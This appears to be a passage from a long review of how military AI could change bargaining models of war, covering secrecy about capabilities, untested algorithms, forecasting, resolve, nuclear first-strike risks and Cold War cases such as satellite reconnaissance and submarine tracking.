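B's silence about the break-in is an example of a problem that Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, expects to be common. Many plans for military AI rely on speed, stealth, manoeuvre and surprise. To threaten a rival with such a capability, a state has to reveal it, and the rival can then prepare. The capability therefore improves the state's prospects in war without improving the deal it can negotiate. Lindsay concludes that if AI adds power without reducing uncertainty, miscalculation and failures of deterrence become more likely. He compares this to cyber operations, which are of little use for deterrence because they depend on hidden flaws.

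The argument's weak point is its assumption that disclosure destroys the advantage, which is only sometimes true. A paint pattern that makes B's image-recognition software mistake a tank for a bus is of little use once B has retrained the software. But a large fleet of autonomous drones would still be an advantage after B had seen it, and so would a faster way of planning supplies.

In the bargaining model, suppose both sides face equal costs of war and share the savings from peace equally, so that a settlement gives A a share equal to its known chance of winning. A will then keep a capability secret and fight if disclosure would lower its chance of winning by more than its cost of war. For example, suppose that cost is 0.1 and the capability raises A's actual chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. If A keeps the secret and fights, it can expect 0.8 minus 0.1, or 0.7. If it reveals the capability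 and two-thirds of the advantage survives B's countermeasures, its chance of winning is 0.7 and the settlement is also worth 0.7. A will therefore reveal the capability if more than two-thirds of the advantage would survive, and otherwise it will fight.

This rule assumes that B suspects nothing. If B knew that such tools were common, it might offer better terms in advance, as the defender sometimes does in Lindsey's model. The rule also implies that lower costs of fighting would give states more reason to hide their capabilities. If machines cut each side's cost to 0.05, A would reveal the capability only if more than five-sixths of the advantage would survive.

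Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, thinks AI makes it especially hard for a state to show that it has a capability while hiding how it works, because the systems are opaque and governments have reasons to keep them secret. Even the engineers who build a generative model struggle to trace how it reached an answer, and its training data is usually proprietary. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman describe how, in arms control, the access that would reassure a rival can also reveal weaknesses for it to exploit in a later war. An article in War on the Rocks applies their point to AI. Governments have long had to choose between concealing and revealing clandestine weapons, and Lindsay's argument draws on Brendan Green and Austin Long's study of how they choose.

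### Militaries that cannot predict their own AI

A government might not know how well its own military AI would perform, even if it wanted to tell others the truth. In *Artificial Intelligence And War*, a report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, Kuntz (2025) argues that the Pentagon lacks the tools to predict how its algorithms would perform in war. Some individual programmes have excellent measures, but Kuntz found no sign of measures across the whole department that could guide a commander or a president.

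Kuntz distinguishes accuracy from robustness. An algorithm is accurate if it picks out enemy tanks, and only enemy tanks, in a particular battle. It is robust if it would also do so in a future battle that differs from earlier ones. A leader deciding whether to risk war needs to know how robust an algorithm is, which is much harder to measure than its accuracy.

An algorithm can become less accurate through drift, a growing difference between its training data and the world in which it operates. Kuntz imagines an algorithm that finds Russian army camps in a forested region. Its training pictures come from winter exercises, when the trees are bare and the army leaves its equipment in plain view. If the invasion comes in spring, when the trees have leaves and the tanks are well camouflaged, the algorithm may be too inaccurate to help. Training it on heat signatures and metal content as well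 as pictures would probably make it more robust, but that would not help on a battlefield where both armies drive Russian tanks. Businesses deal with drift by measuring it and replacing old data. They can do this because new data arrives every day, whereas an army gets most of its data about a war after the war has started.

The problem grows with scale. Kuntz wants the United States to be able to find targets across a whole theatre of war and assign weapons to them fast enough to stop, for example, a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. Israel's Iron Dome does something similar over a small area and has reportedly stopped 90 percent of the missiles aimed at the places it covers, though enough missiles at once would overwhelm it. Kuntz saw no public evidence of a system near theatre scale and thought the difficulties might be impossible to solve.

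The computer scientist David Parnas made much the same objection in the 1980s, when he resigned from a panel advising the Strategic Defense Initiative, the Reagan administration's plan to shoot down ballistic missiles. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* (Lindsay, 2023) revives his argument. The software would have had to tell warheads from decoys without anyone being certain what either would look like. It also couldn't be tested realistically before it was needed. Programmers made other military software reliable by repairing it in the field, and Parnas mentioned debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile war would last 30 to 90 minutes, which would be too short for programmers to make such repairs.

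Lindsay adds that AI's performance depends on the organisation using it. Companies succeed with AI when they have plenty of representative data and clear goals. Wars are rare and differ from one another, commanders and politicians disagree about aims, and the enemy has strong reasons to corrupt the data or fight in ways the AI wasn't trained for. The Carnegie Endowment similarly concludes that US forces could not use autonomous drones to full effect without redesigning their doctrine, force structure, training and logistics. Two armies with identical software could therefore differ greatly in strength.

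Lindsay wrote this in 2023, when AI was far less capable, and his description of AGI as science fiction now looks dated. His point about testing holds up better, because no matter how capable a model is, its owner cannot test it against methods that an enemy is saving for the war.

### When shared doubt becomes a secret

If neither Washington nor Beijing can tell how well Washington's AI would fight, they share the uncertainty, and it need not cause a war. A secret test can turn it into private information, but a deal becomes impossible only if the test is accurate enough. Suppose again that A's new weapon is equally likely to work, giving A a 0.9 chance of winning, or to fail, giving it 0.3. B will concede up to 0.7. If A's test is right 60 percent of the time, a pass raises A's estimate of its chance of winning to 0.66 and its minimum demand to 0.56, so the two can still settle. If the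 test is right 90 percent of the time, a pass raises A's estimate to 0.84 and its minimum to 0.74, which is more than B will concede. A pass rules out a deal once the test is right more than about 83 percent of the time.

This complicates Kuntz's main recommendation, that the Pentagon develop better analytical tools and try out new ways of fighting in closely measured wargames. Such tools would help commanders avoid relying on weapons that do not work, but they would also turn doubt that Washington and Beijing now share into knowledge that only Washington has. Poor tests carry a risk too, because a government that never discovers its AI is weak may refuse terms it should have accepted. Gibilisco and colleagues, whose model does not concern AI, found that states pay to investigate less often when the answer bears on relative strength than when it bears on their own costs. Doubts about AI's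 performance are mostly about strength, so both governments might remain unsure about more of them than a simple comparison of costs and benefits would suggest.

Combat tests a military AI system better than any exercise does. In Operation Epic Fury, US Central Command presumably learned things about Claude's errors that other governments can only guess at. The opposing side also learns which of its decoys drew fire, and if it has poisoned the other side's data, it knows of a weakness that the system's owner is unaware of.

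Exaggerated sales claims about AI can lead states to disagree about their relative strength even when neither is keeping a secret. *War Is from Mars, AI Is from Venus* points out that armed services and contractors gain money and influence by overselling AI, and that few policymakers can evaluate their claims. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon cannot independently verify what its AI vendors deliver. If each government believed its own suppliers, mutual optimism could result. In the standard models, however, a rational government would discount advice from people with something to sell. The argument therefore depends on the further, plausible assumption that leaders discount such advice too little.

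### Machines and the willingness to take losses

AI may also make it harder to judge a state's resolve. A government that sends soldiers shows that it will risk their lives over the issue in dispute. Lindsay argues that sending machines does not show this, because an opponent cannot tell whether the government chose them because they are the best weapons or because it could not tolerate casualties. Game theorists call it "pooling" when determined and timid states act alike.

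Sending machines could even make a state look weaker than if it had done nothing. Suppose an opponent thinks state A is equally likely to be determined or timid. A timid A would send only machines, while a determined A would send machines 60 percent of the time and soldiers 40 percent of the time. If the opponent sees machines, it should lower its estimate of the chance that A is determined from 50 to 37.5 percent.

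Lindsay expects the opponent to look for better evidence elsewhere. It might attack civilians, spread the war to places where the machines are absent, or drag the fighting out to see how much A will endure. He cites research on American drone strikes in Pakistan as consistent with this.

The argument assumes that rivals judge a state's determination by the lives it puts at risk. But the price of the machines or the danger of a wider war can also serve as costly signals. Low casualties could make some threats more believable, too. If fighting reduces A's payoff by only 0.02 instead of 0.1, A will fight for smaller gains, and its rival can work that out without knowing anything about A's courage. The argument is also weaker if machines could win the war alone, because a state's willingness to lose people would then hardly matter. If soldiers would have to follow the machines, the rival's doubts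 about A's willingness to lose people would be reasonable, and A would have done nothing to remove them.

According to Lonergan, handing decisions to machines might strengthen a threat if the rival knew about it. But a threat works only if the rival also believes that complying will keep it safe. The rival has less reason to believe this if nobody can easily call the machines back, or if it is unsure whether anybody can.

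### Cheaper fighting and greater damage

A wider bargaining range also lets the two sides disagree more about their chances of winning and still reach a deal. A settlement is possible as long as their estimates of their own chances add up to no more than 1 plus the total cost of war. With costs of 0.1 each, two states that both put their chances at 0.6 can only just reach a deal. If machines cut each side's cost to 0.05, the same estimates rule out a deal.

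The basic model is enough to show that lower costs of war on both sides make misjudgements more dangerous. Lower costs do not start a war between states that agree about who would win.

It is less clear that AI will lower the costs of war. AI keeps some soldiers away from the front, but Lindsay notes that it also makes the enemy's forces easier to destroy. If A's cost falls to 0.05 and B's rises to 0.25, the range of settlements both sides prefer to war widens from 0.2 to 0.3. With A's chance of winning at 0.6, it runs from 0.55 to 0.85. Peace would be easier to keep, though perhaps on much worse terms for B. If both sides had such weapons, both might face higher costs than before. Lindsay observes that in Ukraine both armies have used drones in a war of attrition, and better information has sometimes increased the need for large forces.

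AI can also raise the stakes of a dispute. Lindsay suggests that AI could make Taiwan more important to the United States because the island produces a large share of the world's advanced chips. If a disputed good became twice as valuable to both sides while a war would do the same damage, each side's loss from war, as a share of the good's value, would fall from 0.1 to 0.05. The bargaining range would be half as wide, as it would be if machines had halved the damage from fighting.

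### Reasons to exaggerate and reasons to understate

A state gains by exaggerating its strength if a rival would respond with concessions, and by understating it if the rival would respond with countermeasures or an attack. Suppose A, by looking stronger, would gain another 0.2 of the good if B gave way but lose 0.3 if B sabotaged A's AI programme. A then gains by exaggerating if the chance of sabotage is below 40 percent, and does better to look weak if the chance is higher.

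States have long exaggerated their military strength. According to a well-known story, the Soviet Union made its air force look larger by flying the same planes over a parade more than once. A sceptical observer could in principle have checked by counting planes on airfields, but there is no equivalent way to check claims about software.

Understatement matters most in a race towards superintelligence. According to AI Frontiers, a state would probably play down its progress so that rivals do not sabotage it, perhaps with propaganda that AI helps to design. A rival that saw through the propaganda would have more reason to be alarmed. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to think an outright attack is unlikely: officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and the United States and China both have nuclear weapons. They think an attack would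 be more likely if a rival's AI were plainly improving itself very quickly. The state advancing fastest therefore has the most to gain from hiding its progress.

In the strict models, such statements about military strength are cheap talk and deceive nobody. The harm is that rivals can no longer believe honest statements either. If a state can gain only by looking strong, its rival can believe it when it admits weakness, and if it can gain only by looking weak, its rival can believe a claim of strength. When an AI-enabled state might want to look either strong or weak, both kinds of statement are hard to believe. This holds only if the rival does not know which motive is stronger at the time.

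*AI Prediction Services and Risks of War*, a forum post, argues that better forecasting would not remove uncertainty about military strength. Military capabilities are hard to predict and easy to misrepresent, so states facing better forecasters would look for new ways to create uncertainty. Their success would depend on whether deception improves as fast as detection, which the bargaining models cannot determine.

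### Why Lindsay calls the net effect indeterminate

Lindsay sorts AI's effects by the four parts of the simplest bargaining model: the power to win a war, the costs of fighting, the demands each side makes, and uncertainty about any of these. AI can change all four, in different directions and by different amounts. Power that both sides recognise should bring concessions instead of war, but miscalculation becomes more likely when a state has to hide its power. Governments also face a trade-off between influence and stability, because seeking more influence usually means accepting a greater risk of war. The model does not determine which they will prefer. Lindsay therefore calls AI's effect on national security "profoundly indeterminant".

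Making military strength harder to judge does not necessarily increase the danger. Lonergan cites Edward Geist's argument that AI may be better at deceiving an enemy than at finding its forces. That would help preserve nuclear deterrence, because a state that cannot locate all its rival's weapons cannot count on destroying them in a first strike.

Some of these arguments need more assumptions than others. The standard models alone show that a larger hidden difference in strength gives a rival more reason to risk war, and that lower costs of war for both sides leave less room for error. The argument from secrecy also depends on the assumption that disclosing an advantage would destroy much of it. A military's doubts about its own AI become dangerous only if one side resolves them privately or leaders are overconfident, and the argument about resolve depends on how rivals interpret the use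 of machines.

Even the two effects that follow directly from the models can cancel out. If AI doubled both the hidden difference in strength and the total cost of war in the original single-offer game, A's threshold for gambling would stay at 40 percent. Doubling the hidden difference and halving the cost would lower the threshold to 14 percent, while doubling only the cost would raise it to 57 percent.

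## Arguments that AI could reduce miscalculation

AI might also help governments judge their rivals better, or make them too unsure of their own forces to attack. Other writers doubt that it will upset the balance between nuclear-armed states. The first two arguments are in tension, because the first relies on AI reducing governments' uncertainty and the second on AI increasing it.

### Shared forecasts

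*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) is a set of essays commissioned by the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania. The essays differ on whether a faster race to build AGI would be safer. The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks it could be. She thinks the main danger lies in the period before AGI, when governments cannot tell how far a rival has got or what it would do in a crisis. She compares this period to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply unsure of each other and went through crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba.

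Kreps also expects AGI to help governments think through a crisis. It could estimate the economic damage from sanctions, the domestic effects of a blockade, or the chance that a proxy war would spread. Governments and companies would build their own simulators and agree on how to test them, which assumptions to use and how to present the results, rather than share a single system under United Nations control, which she considers implausible. Kreps thinks AI's tendency to produce similar outputs, which critics complain about in writing and art, would be useful here, because rivals with similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

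Shared simulators could correct the mutual optimism that arises when both sides read the same public evidence in their own favour. In the earlier example, A put its chance of winning at 0.6 and B put its own at 0.7, so no deal satisfied both. If this bias alone caused the disagreement, and both sides trusted a simulator that estimated A's chance at 0.5, any share for A between 0.4 and 0.6 would satisfy both. Fearon accepted in 1995 that errors of reasoning might cause more disagreements about strength than secrets do, so the gain could be large.

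Simulators would do less to prevent miscalculation caused by secrets, because their forecasts depend on the data governments provide. If B were weak, it would gain just as much by giving a shared simulator false data about its drones as by lying to A directly, so A has no more reason to trust the forecast than to trust B.

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan et al., 2025) argues that a more intelligent bargainer still has to weigh a better deal against the risk of a refusal, so general advances in AI may not solve the problem. The paper suggests a possible exception, which is that AI agents might be able to prove private facts about themselves.

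### Forecasts that are good but not perfect

A government could use AI to estimate a rival's strength from evidence the rival does not control. This would reduce private information, but it would not always reduce the risk of war.

In the single-offer game, A gambles on a low offer if it is more than 40 percent sure that B is weak. If A starts out 50 percent sure, it gambles, and war follows whenever B is strong, which is half the time. If A also has a forecaster that identifies B correctly 80 percent of the time, whether B is weak or strong, it makes the low offer only when the forecast is "weak". War then happens only when B is strong and the forecast is wrong, which is 10 percent of the time.

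Suppose A had initially been only 30 percent sure that its opponent was weak. Without a forecast, it would have made the safe offer and avoided war. A forecast of "weak" would have raised its confidence to 63 percent, enough to make it gamble, so the same forecaster would have raised the risk of war from zero to 14 percent.

| Accuracy of A's forecaster | Risk of war if A starts out 50% sure that B is weak | Risk of war if A starts out 30% sure |
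|---|---|---|
| No forecaster | 50% | 0% |
| 65% | 17.5% | 24.5% |
| 80% | 10% | 14% |
| 95% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

A mediocre forecaster is more dangerous than a better or worse one when the government using it would otherwise have been cautious. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from OpenAI, similarly argues, without a formal model, that better awareness can encourage adventurism by making leaders confident of victory.

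Rivals would also try to distort the forecasts. A weak B would benefit from being forecast as strong, so it would have a reason to spend money on deception. For this reason, *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* argues that better prediction should make war less likely between a great power and a small one, but change little between two great powers. The claim about small powers is itself doubtful, because the post also suggests that better forecasts could let a great power attack a small one more cheaply.

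Some defences against prediction are simple. In his essay for the RAND volume, Fearon imagines a general who chooses a line of attack by tossing a coin in private. No AI could predict the choice before the order went out.

Rival governments might also not trust the same forecasts. The forum post warns that each might run its own national forecasting service and stick to its own evidence, much as political camps did with models of the pandemic. AI could also create new secrets. Pruet and colleagues point out that research inside a small data centre might uncover what a rival is hiding, while the rival could not see the research.

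### Limits on predicting wars

Fearon doubts that any AI could predict whether the United States and China will fight in 2028, or whether a war between them would turn nuclear. Too much depends on interactions that nobody can observe, and there are more of them the further ahead one looks. Giving a probability would be easier than giving a yes or no, but forecasters improve by checking their predictions against results, and wars between great powers are so rare that there are almost no results to check. AI might build better simulations, but a government would struggle to tell whether a new forecast was more accurate or badly misleading.

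Karl Mueller, another contributor to the volume, also expects that decisions to go to war will be among the hardest things for AGI to predict. Tests so far have had mixed results. *The Limits of LLM Forecasting* (Nemkova, 2026) found that two older language models predicted escalation less well than a simple regression, while *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) found that newer models often reasoned well about the 2026 Middle East conflict.

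To help with bargaining, Kreps's simulators would only have to estimate who would win a war and how much each side would lose, not whether war will break out. That task is narrower, but there is the same lack of data for testing it. The governments could still reach a deal if both doubted the estimates, but the risk is that one of them trusts its own simulator too much.

### Openness and speed

Kreps assumes moderate transparency, in which governments and leading companies can see how rivals' models score on tests, how much computing power went into training them, and similar signs of progress, but not the full designs. She admits that a state that opens up while its rival does not may fall behind, because developers can copy code, conceal it or disclose it selectively. China, for example, might choose secrecy to gain an advantage in modelling crises or in deception. But she argues that even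 rivals want to avoid a catastrophic mistake, and that they could open up in small steps that each side can verify.

Her conclusion depends heavily on this assumption. Faster progress does not remove the benefit of secrecy and may increase it, because the leading state has the most reason to fear sabotage.

The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage thinks speed is dangerous. Competing companies do less safety work than they should. Two years before he wrote, they sometimes held a finished model back for many months, but outside testing now usually lasts days or weeks. Governments would also have less time to adjust. Stable deterrence in the Cold War took years of theory, diplomacy and military talks, but a breakthrough in AI could change the balance in weeks or months. He also warns of a "flash war", named after the stock-market flash crash of 2010, in which automated systems react to each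 other faster than leaders can understand what is happening.

Kreps and Brundage also disagree about timing. Kreps expected full AGI to take 15 to 30 years. Brundage predicted that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every economically valuable task done on a computer better and more cheaply than people. If he is right, the ambiguous period will be short whatever governments do, and they will gain little by shortening it further.

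Openness can also make a commitment problem worse. According to Pruet and colleagues, a trailing state has little reason to attack if AI's benefits arrive gradually, but more reason if a small lead could suddenly become decisive. In the second case, a trailing state that could clearly see the leader's progress would know how long it had left to act. Britain in the 1930s also moved closer to war as it learned more about its opponent.

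### Doubt about one's own forces

Fearon suggests that states might keep the peace because they are unsure of their own armed forces. He expects AI to make it easier to break into the systems that militaries use to communicate, gather intelligence and find targets. Commanders might not know whether an enemy was already inside their networks, or whether a failure was sabotage or an ordinary fault, so they would have less confidence in almost any complex operation. Fearon thinks this doubt could be a "mild force for peace" if it is roughly equal on both sides, because starting an operation becomes riskier.

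In the simplest bargaining model, uncertainty that both sides share does not change the bargaining range, so if it helps prevent war, it must do so in some other way.

Doubts about a state's networks may affect the attacker more, because it needs many units to act on schedule. In the earlier example of a first-strike advantage, A needed at least 0.65 of the good and B at least 0.45, so no deal was possible. If these doubts took 0.1 off each side's chance of winning when it attacked, A would need only 0.55 and B only 0.35, and they could settle.

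Doubt about whether hidden break-ins would decide a war can also make secrets about weapons matter less. Suppose that in the single-offer game there is a 50 percent chance that break-ins would settle the war regardless of either side's weapons, and that each side would then be equally likely to win. A's chance of winning falls from 0.7 to 0.6 against a weak B and rises from 0.4 to 0.45 against a strong B. This halves the gap, so A risks war only if it is more than 57 percent sure that B is weak, up from 40 percent. Bas and Schub assume that leaders are risk-averse on average, and such leaders would be even more cautious.

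These effects disappear if the doubt is one-sided. Fearon notes that a state that could both find every intruder in its own systems and disable its rival's systems would be in a much stronger position to attack, at least for a while. If it kept this capability secret, it might also want more than its rival would concede, like the state that privately tested its new weapon. Fearon does not know whether such a capability is realistic, or whether a state could acquire it without its rival noticing.

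States that are equally skilled at hacking may not have equal doubts about winning, because an intruder knows about its break-in and the victim may not. Suppose two states are evenly matched, each has broken into the other's networks with probability one half, and a break-in by one side alone raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 0.8. A state that has broken in puts its own chance at 0.65, since its rival may have done the same. If both have broken in, their estimates add up to 1.3, and with war costs of 0.1 each, no division of the disputed stake satisfies both.

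The doubt can prevent war only if each state is also unsure whether its own break-ins still work. If each thought there was an even chance that the other had found and blocked its access, each would put its own chance of winning at about 0.58, and the two could settle.

Such one-sided knowledge already occurs. According to *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race*, Chinese hackers in the Volt Typhoon operation were inside critical American infrastructure for years before they were discovered in 2023. The essay nevertheless argues that doubt should push all governments towards cooperation, because none can be confident of winning an AI race. Experts disagree even about what current AI can do, and no government can be sure what its rival has stolen or invented. The essay concedes that a state that believed it was losing might take extreme measures, possibly including nuclear ones, so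 the prospect of one side gaining confidence is itself a danger.

Pruet and colleagues are less sure that the doubt will last. If governments are holding back only because they do not yet know what AI can do, this may be a period of "false stability". A secret test or a breakthrough could end the doubt for one side before the other.

### Nuclear weapons and the difficulty of a disarming strike

AI could be most dangerous if it gave one nuclear power confidence that it could disarm another. Fearon thinks this is unlikely. A nuclear-armed state is dangerous to invade because it can destroy the invader's cities even after losing on the battlefield. North Korea has less than half of South Korea's population and a tiny economy, but its nuclear weapons protect it from far more powerful states. AI would change this only if it enabled a first strike that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons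 or a near-perfect defence against them.

A first strike would have to hit submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores of weapons at almost the same time. Thousands of steps would have to go right, nobody could rehearse the whole operation, and the defender could add decoys.

Even a very low failure rate would leave a serious risk. If a rival keeps 200 warheads at separate sites and each attack on a site succeeds 99 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of destroying them all is about 13 percent. At a 99.9 percent success rate, the chance rises to 82 percent, which still leaves nearly a one-in-five chance that at least one warhead survives. Without a realistic test, the attacker could not find out whether its success rate was 99 or 99.9 percent.

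Hacking the rival's command systems would disable its weapons only temporarily, so the attacker would have to follow up with bombing or a change of government. States can also isolate these systems more completely from outside networks. A near-perfect missile defence would face missiles that change course unpredictably, and a determined state could smuggle small bombs across a border much as traffickers smuggle drugs.

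Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, is also sceptical that AI will expose nuclear forces. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (2026), he explains that an attacker that spots a mobile launcher still has to send the launcher's location to a weapon, and the launcher may have moved by the time the weapon arrives. Tracking submarines would take a very large number of sensors and advances in batteries and miniature electronics, as well as AI.

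Horowitz accepts that the danger would grow if all these technologies improved faster than most experts assume. Pruet and colleagues imagine AI speeding up research on undersea sensing tenfold, which would bring a century's worth of progress in a decade. The submarines that the United States now plans to build would be in service for much longer than that. Fearon expects threatened states to respond with new ways to hide or deliver their weapons, though he admits that such an arms race has its own dangers.

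### Confidence in nuclear forces and trust in machines

Horowitz links stability to a state's confidence in its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate after absorbing a nuclear attack. A government that is sure its weapons would survive has little reason to take risks with AI in its nuclear forces, while one that fears losing them may automate its warning or launch systems so that it can respond in time. On this reasoning, North Korea or even Pakistan might be more tempted to automate than the United States. But a rival's advances in AI surveillance could destroy the confidence that keeps a state cautious.

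AI could help prevent a mistaken launch by recognising missiles sooner, which would give leaders more time to think. How well they used that time would depend on how far they trusted the system. In 1983 a Soviet computer reported an American nuclear attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it had malfunctioned. Horowitz fears that in future an officer in Petrov's position might defer to the machine.

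Horowitz expects the danger to be greatest when a technology is new and people overrate it. After some accidents, they may trust it too little and ignore good warnings. With more experience, their trust should come to match its performance. This is a conceptual model, and he says there is too little evidence about AI in nuclear forces to test it.

### What leaders believe about AI

Mueller argues that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on how fast it is actually progressing. This is a problem for Fearon's argument because nobody can test a disarming strike. That will keep a careful leader from relying on one, but it also means a frightened leader cannot confirm that a rival's strike would fail.

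Fear of being attacked first can make a government willing to strike at much lower odds of success. Suppose that retaliation would do a government 100 times as much harm as a successful first strike would do it good. In calm times it would strike only if it were more than 99 percent sure of success. In a crisis, it might come to see a 70 percent chance that its rival would otherwise strike first, doing as much damage as retaliation would. A first strike with only a 30 percent chance of success would then look slightly better than waiting. Fearon considers this kind of mutual fear a more likely danger than a planned attack in peacetime.

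Mueller focuses on preventive attacks against AI programmes. He notes that desperate states sometimes start disastrous wars, as Japan did in 1941, and that Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly desperate. But he thinks they might also be content to let the Americans win the race and then copy them. He observes that deterrence usually works and that leaders tend to avoid risks they recognise as large. He sees no clear reason why deterrence should work less well in disputes about AI, unless leaders come to believe that AI makes the world much more dangerous.

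He therefore advises a state that leads the AGI race not to exaggerate what AGI could do in war. The American government has limited control over this, because AI companies get more attention than it does and have reasons to make large claims to investors, which could alarm Chinese officials.

### From wrestling matches to auctions

Nuclear weapons also change which private information matters. Fearon compares a conventional war between great powers to a wrestling match, which depends on size, strength and skill. A crisis between nuclear powers is more like an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a greater risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing the conventional fighting can still raise its bid, so the outcome depends heavily on how much each side cares about the issue. In the bargaining model, this makes p less important and the costs a and b, which reflect resolve, more important.

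Hidden AI capabilities therefore matter less when a nuclear state's survival is at stake than in disputes over territory that neither side would risk its cities for. Fearon also thinks AI-assisted targeting could help China disable American forces early in an attack on Taiwan, so an error about relative strength could still start a war between nuclear powers.

A shift in uncertainty from strength to resolve does not make bargaining safe either. Fey and Ramsay showed that more determined states can still get better terms only by running some risk of war, and in Fearon's auction that risk is of nuclear war.

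An AI that could infer intentions might show a government how far its rival was prepared to go, which even a perfect simulator of battles could not do. Pruet and colleagues consider an extreme case in which AI works out roughly what a cabinet said in private, without a spy or a leak. If such inferences were reliable, and governments knew it, a timid state could no longer bluff and a determined one would not have to run risks to be believed. If they were unreliable but leaders trusted them, a government might press a demand in the mistaken belief that its rival would give way.

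## The historical record on secrecy, surveillance and war

Military AI is too new for anyone to have measured its effect on peace, so the closest evidence comes from earlier technologies that exposed military strength or depended on hiding it. Of these, researchers have studied reconnaissance satellites most directly. If secrets about armed forces cause wars, countries that can see each other's forces from orbit should fight less.

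### Satellites and surprise attack

*Spying from Space* (2021), by the political scientists Bryan Early and Erik Gartzke, compared countries with and without reconnaissance satellites, using records from 1950 to 2010 of militarised disputes, in which one state threatens, displays or uses force against another. Countries with satellites were significantly less likely to suffer a large-scale attack. Early and Gartzke wrote for the Lowy Institute that this held after they accounted for national power, distance, alliances and existing rivalries. They wrote in Good Authority that commercial satellite images became widely available only around 2000, but that a limited test suggested these also reduce aggression.

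Neither summary gives the size of the effect or lists nuclear weapons among the rival explanations. The second omission matters because the United States, the Soviet Union and China all had nuclear weapons before they had spy satellites, and those weapons may have deterred attacks on them. But satellites could also look less useful than they are, because countries that expect conflict have the most reason to buy them.

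If satellites did prevent attacks, they may have done so by making surprise harder, which is Early and Gartzke's main explanation, rather than by correcting beliefs about who was stronger. An army preparing a large invasion has to gather where satellites can see it, and its commanders know this. A country that trusts its satellites also has less need to strike first out of fear.

A large first-strike advantage can cause war even when neither side has secrets. In the earlier example, A won with probability 0.75 if it attacked first and 0.45 if B did, so no deal satisfied both. If satellites narrowed those chances to 0.65 and 0.55, A would need at least 0.55 of the good and B at least 0.35, so they could settle. The satellite study therefore supports the idea that watching rivals helps keep the peace, but it is weaker evidence that private information about strength causes wars.

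Spy satellites are also unusual because they still work when the target knows about them. According to Gallagher and Steinbruner in *Reconsidering the Rules for Space Security*, a 1950 RAND report predicted that Soviet leaders would see the loss of secrecy as a lasting threat to their security, but the satellites would at first fly too high to shoot down. By contrast, a government that discovers a hacker in its network can fix the weakness that let the hacker in. Early and Gartzke argue that a state is tempted to save a stolen secret for an attack, but usually wins concessions with an advantage that everyone can see.

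AI could help with both kinds of spying. Software that searches commercial satellite pictures for tanks would extend the benefits of satellites to countries with few trained analysts. Software that breaks into a rival's command network would give a government knowledge it would have to keep secret. The satellite result is a reasonable guide only to the first kind of software. Even there, *AI Prediction Services and Risks of War* treats the result as weak support for the informational theory, because states that can no longer hide their tanks may put more effort into hacking and other secret activity.

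### When states reveal a secret capability

Lindsay argues that secret weapons make poor threats, which suggests that states will usually keep them hidden. Green and Long (2020) argue in *Conceal or Reveal* that this is less true in a long peacetime rivalry, when a state can gain politically from looking strong. They expect a state to reveal a capability if the rival would be slow to counter it and the state has, or could develop, another way to do the same job.

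The main case in *Invisible Doomsday Machines* (Green and Long, 2017) is the American hunt for Soviet submarines that carried nuclear missiles. In the 1960s the missiles had a short range, so the submarines had to come fairly close to the United States, and the US Navy became very good at tracking them. According to the paper, American leaders kept this ability secret because they feared that the Soviet Union would respond, for instance by making its submarines quieter.

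American officials hid their intentions toward Soviet ballistic missile submarines less carefully than their capabilities. The Center for Naval Analyses' *U.S. Declaratory Policy on Soviet SSBN Security, 1970 to 1985* (1986) concluded that a reasonable analyst reading official American statements since 1970 would infer that the submarines were targets. Moscow could therefore guess the US Navy's aims without knowing how well the Navy could carry them out.

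A spy ring then told the Soviet Union about the tracking. The Soviets took countermeasures, and the United States needed years to recover part of what it had lost. Soviet missiles were also gaining range, and the submarines began to patrol in defended waters near home. In *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, Holmes (2020) attributes this retreat to improvements in Western submarine hunting. According to the introduction to Cote's history of the contest, truly quiet Soviet nuclear submarines arrived in the mid-1980s.

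The case shows that fear of countermeasures can be well founded. It is weaker evidence for a general rule about when states reveal their secrets, because it concerns one rivalry and one kind of warfare, but Green and Long's shorter examples fit the same pattern. In the early 1980s, according to East German intelligence sources, the United States had an electronic warfare programme called Canopy Wing for disrupting Soviet military command. Washington kept the programme secret because it would have been hard to replace and the Soviet Union could probably have fixed the weaknesses cheaply. After a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, however, Washington released recordings of Soviet air-defence radio to show that Moscow was lying. The United States had other ways to listen, and the Soviet air-defence forces were likely to resist an expensive overhaul of their communications.

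The United States apparently let the Soviet Union learn that its stealth aircraft were hard to detect while feeding it false information about how they worked. In 1988 the CIA had no evidence that the Soviet Union had built a system to counter the aircraft.

Green and Long's two conditions apply fairly directly to military AI, but rivals may be able to respond faster. The Soviet Union took years to design and build new submarines, whereas a software developer can sometimes fix a flaw in days. If rivals can respond that quickly, states have more reason to conceal AI capabilities than they had to conceal most Cold War weapons.

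Concealment can also make a weapon less effective because, as Holmes points out, a weapon may perform badly if its users never practise with it in realistic conditions. Even in classified war games, many American players do not know what their own side's most secret programmes can do and have to assume that they work. One war gamer called such capabilities "magic pixie dust". A secret AI system would have the same problem, and its users would have less chance to find its errors before a war.

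The submarine contest also bears on the sceptical argument that AI will not expose nuclear forces. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike* concludes that American intelligence on submarines and mobile missiles was much better than most analysts realised, and that such forces have been more vulnerable than their reputation suggests. The United States had a large hidden advantage in the most important weapons of the Cold War, and no war followed. This is somewhat reassuring, but only about nuclear rivals, because tracking most of the submarines did not guarantee destroying them all, and the damage from a nuclear war would have far outweighed anything in dispute for both countries.

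### The bomber gap

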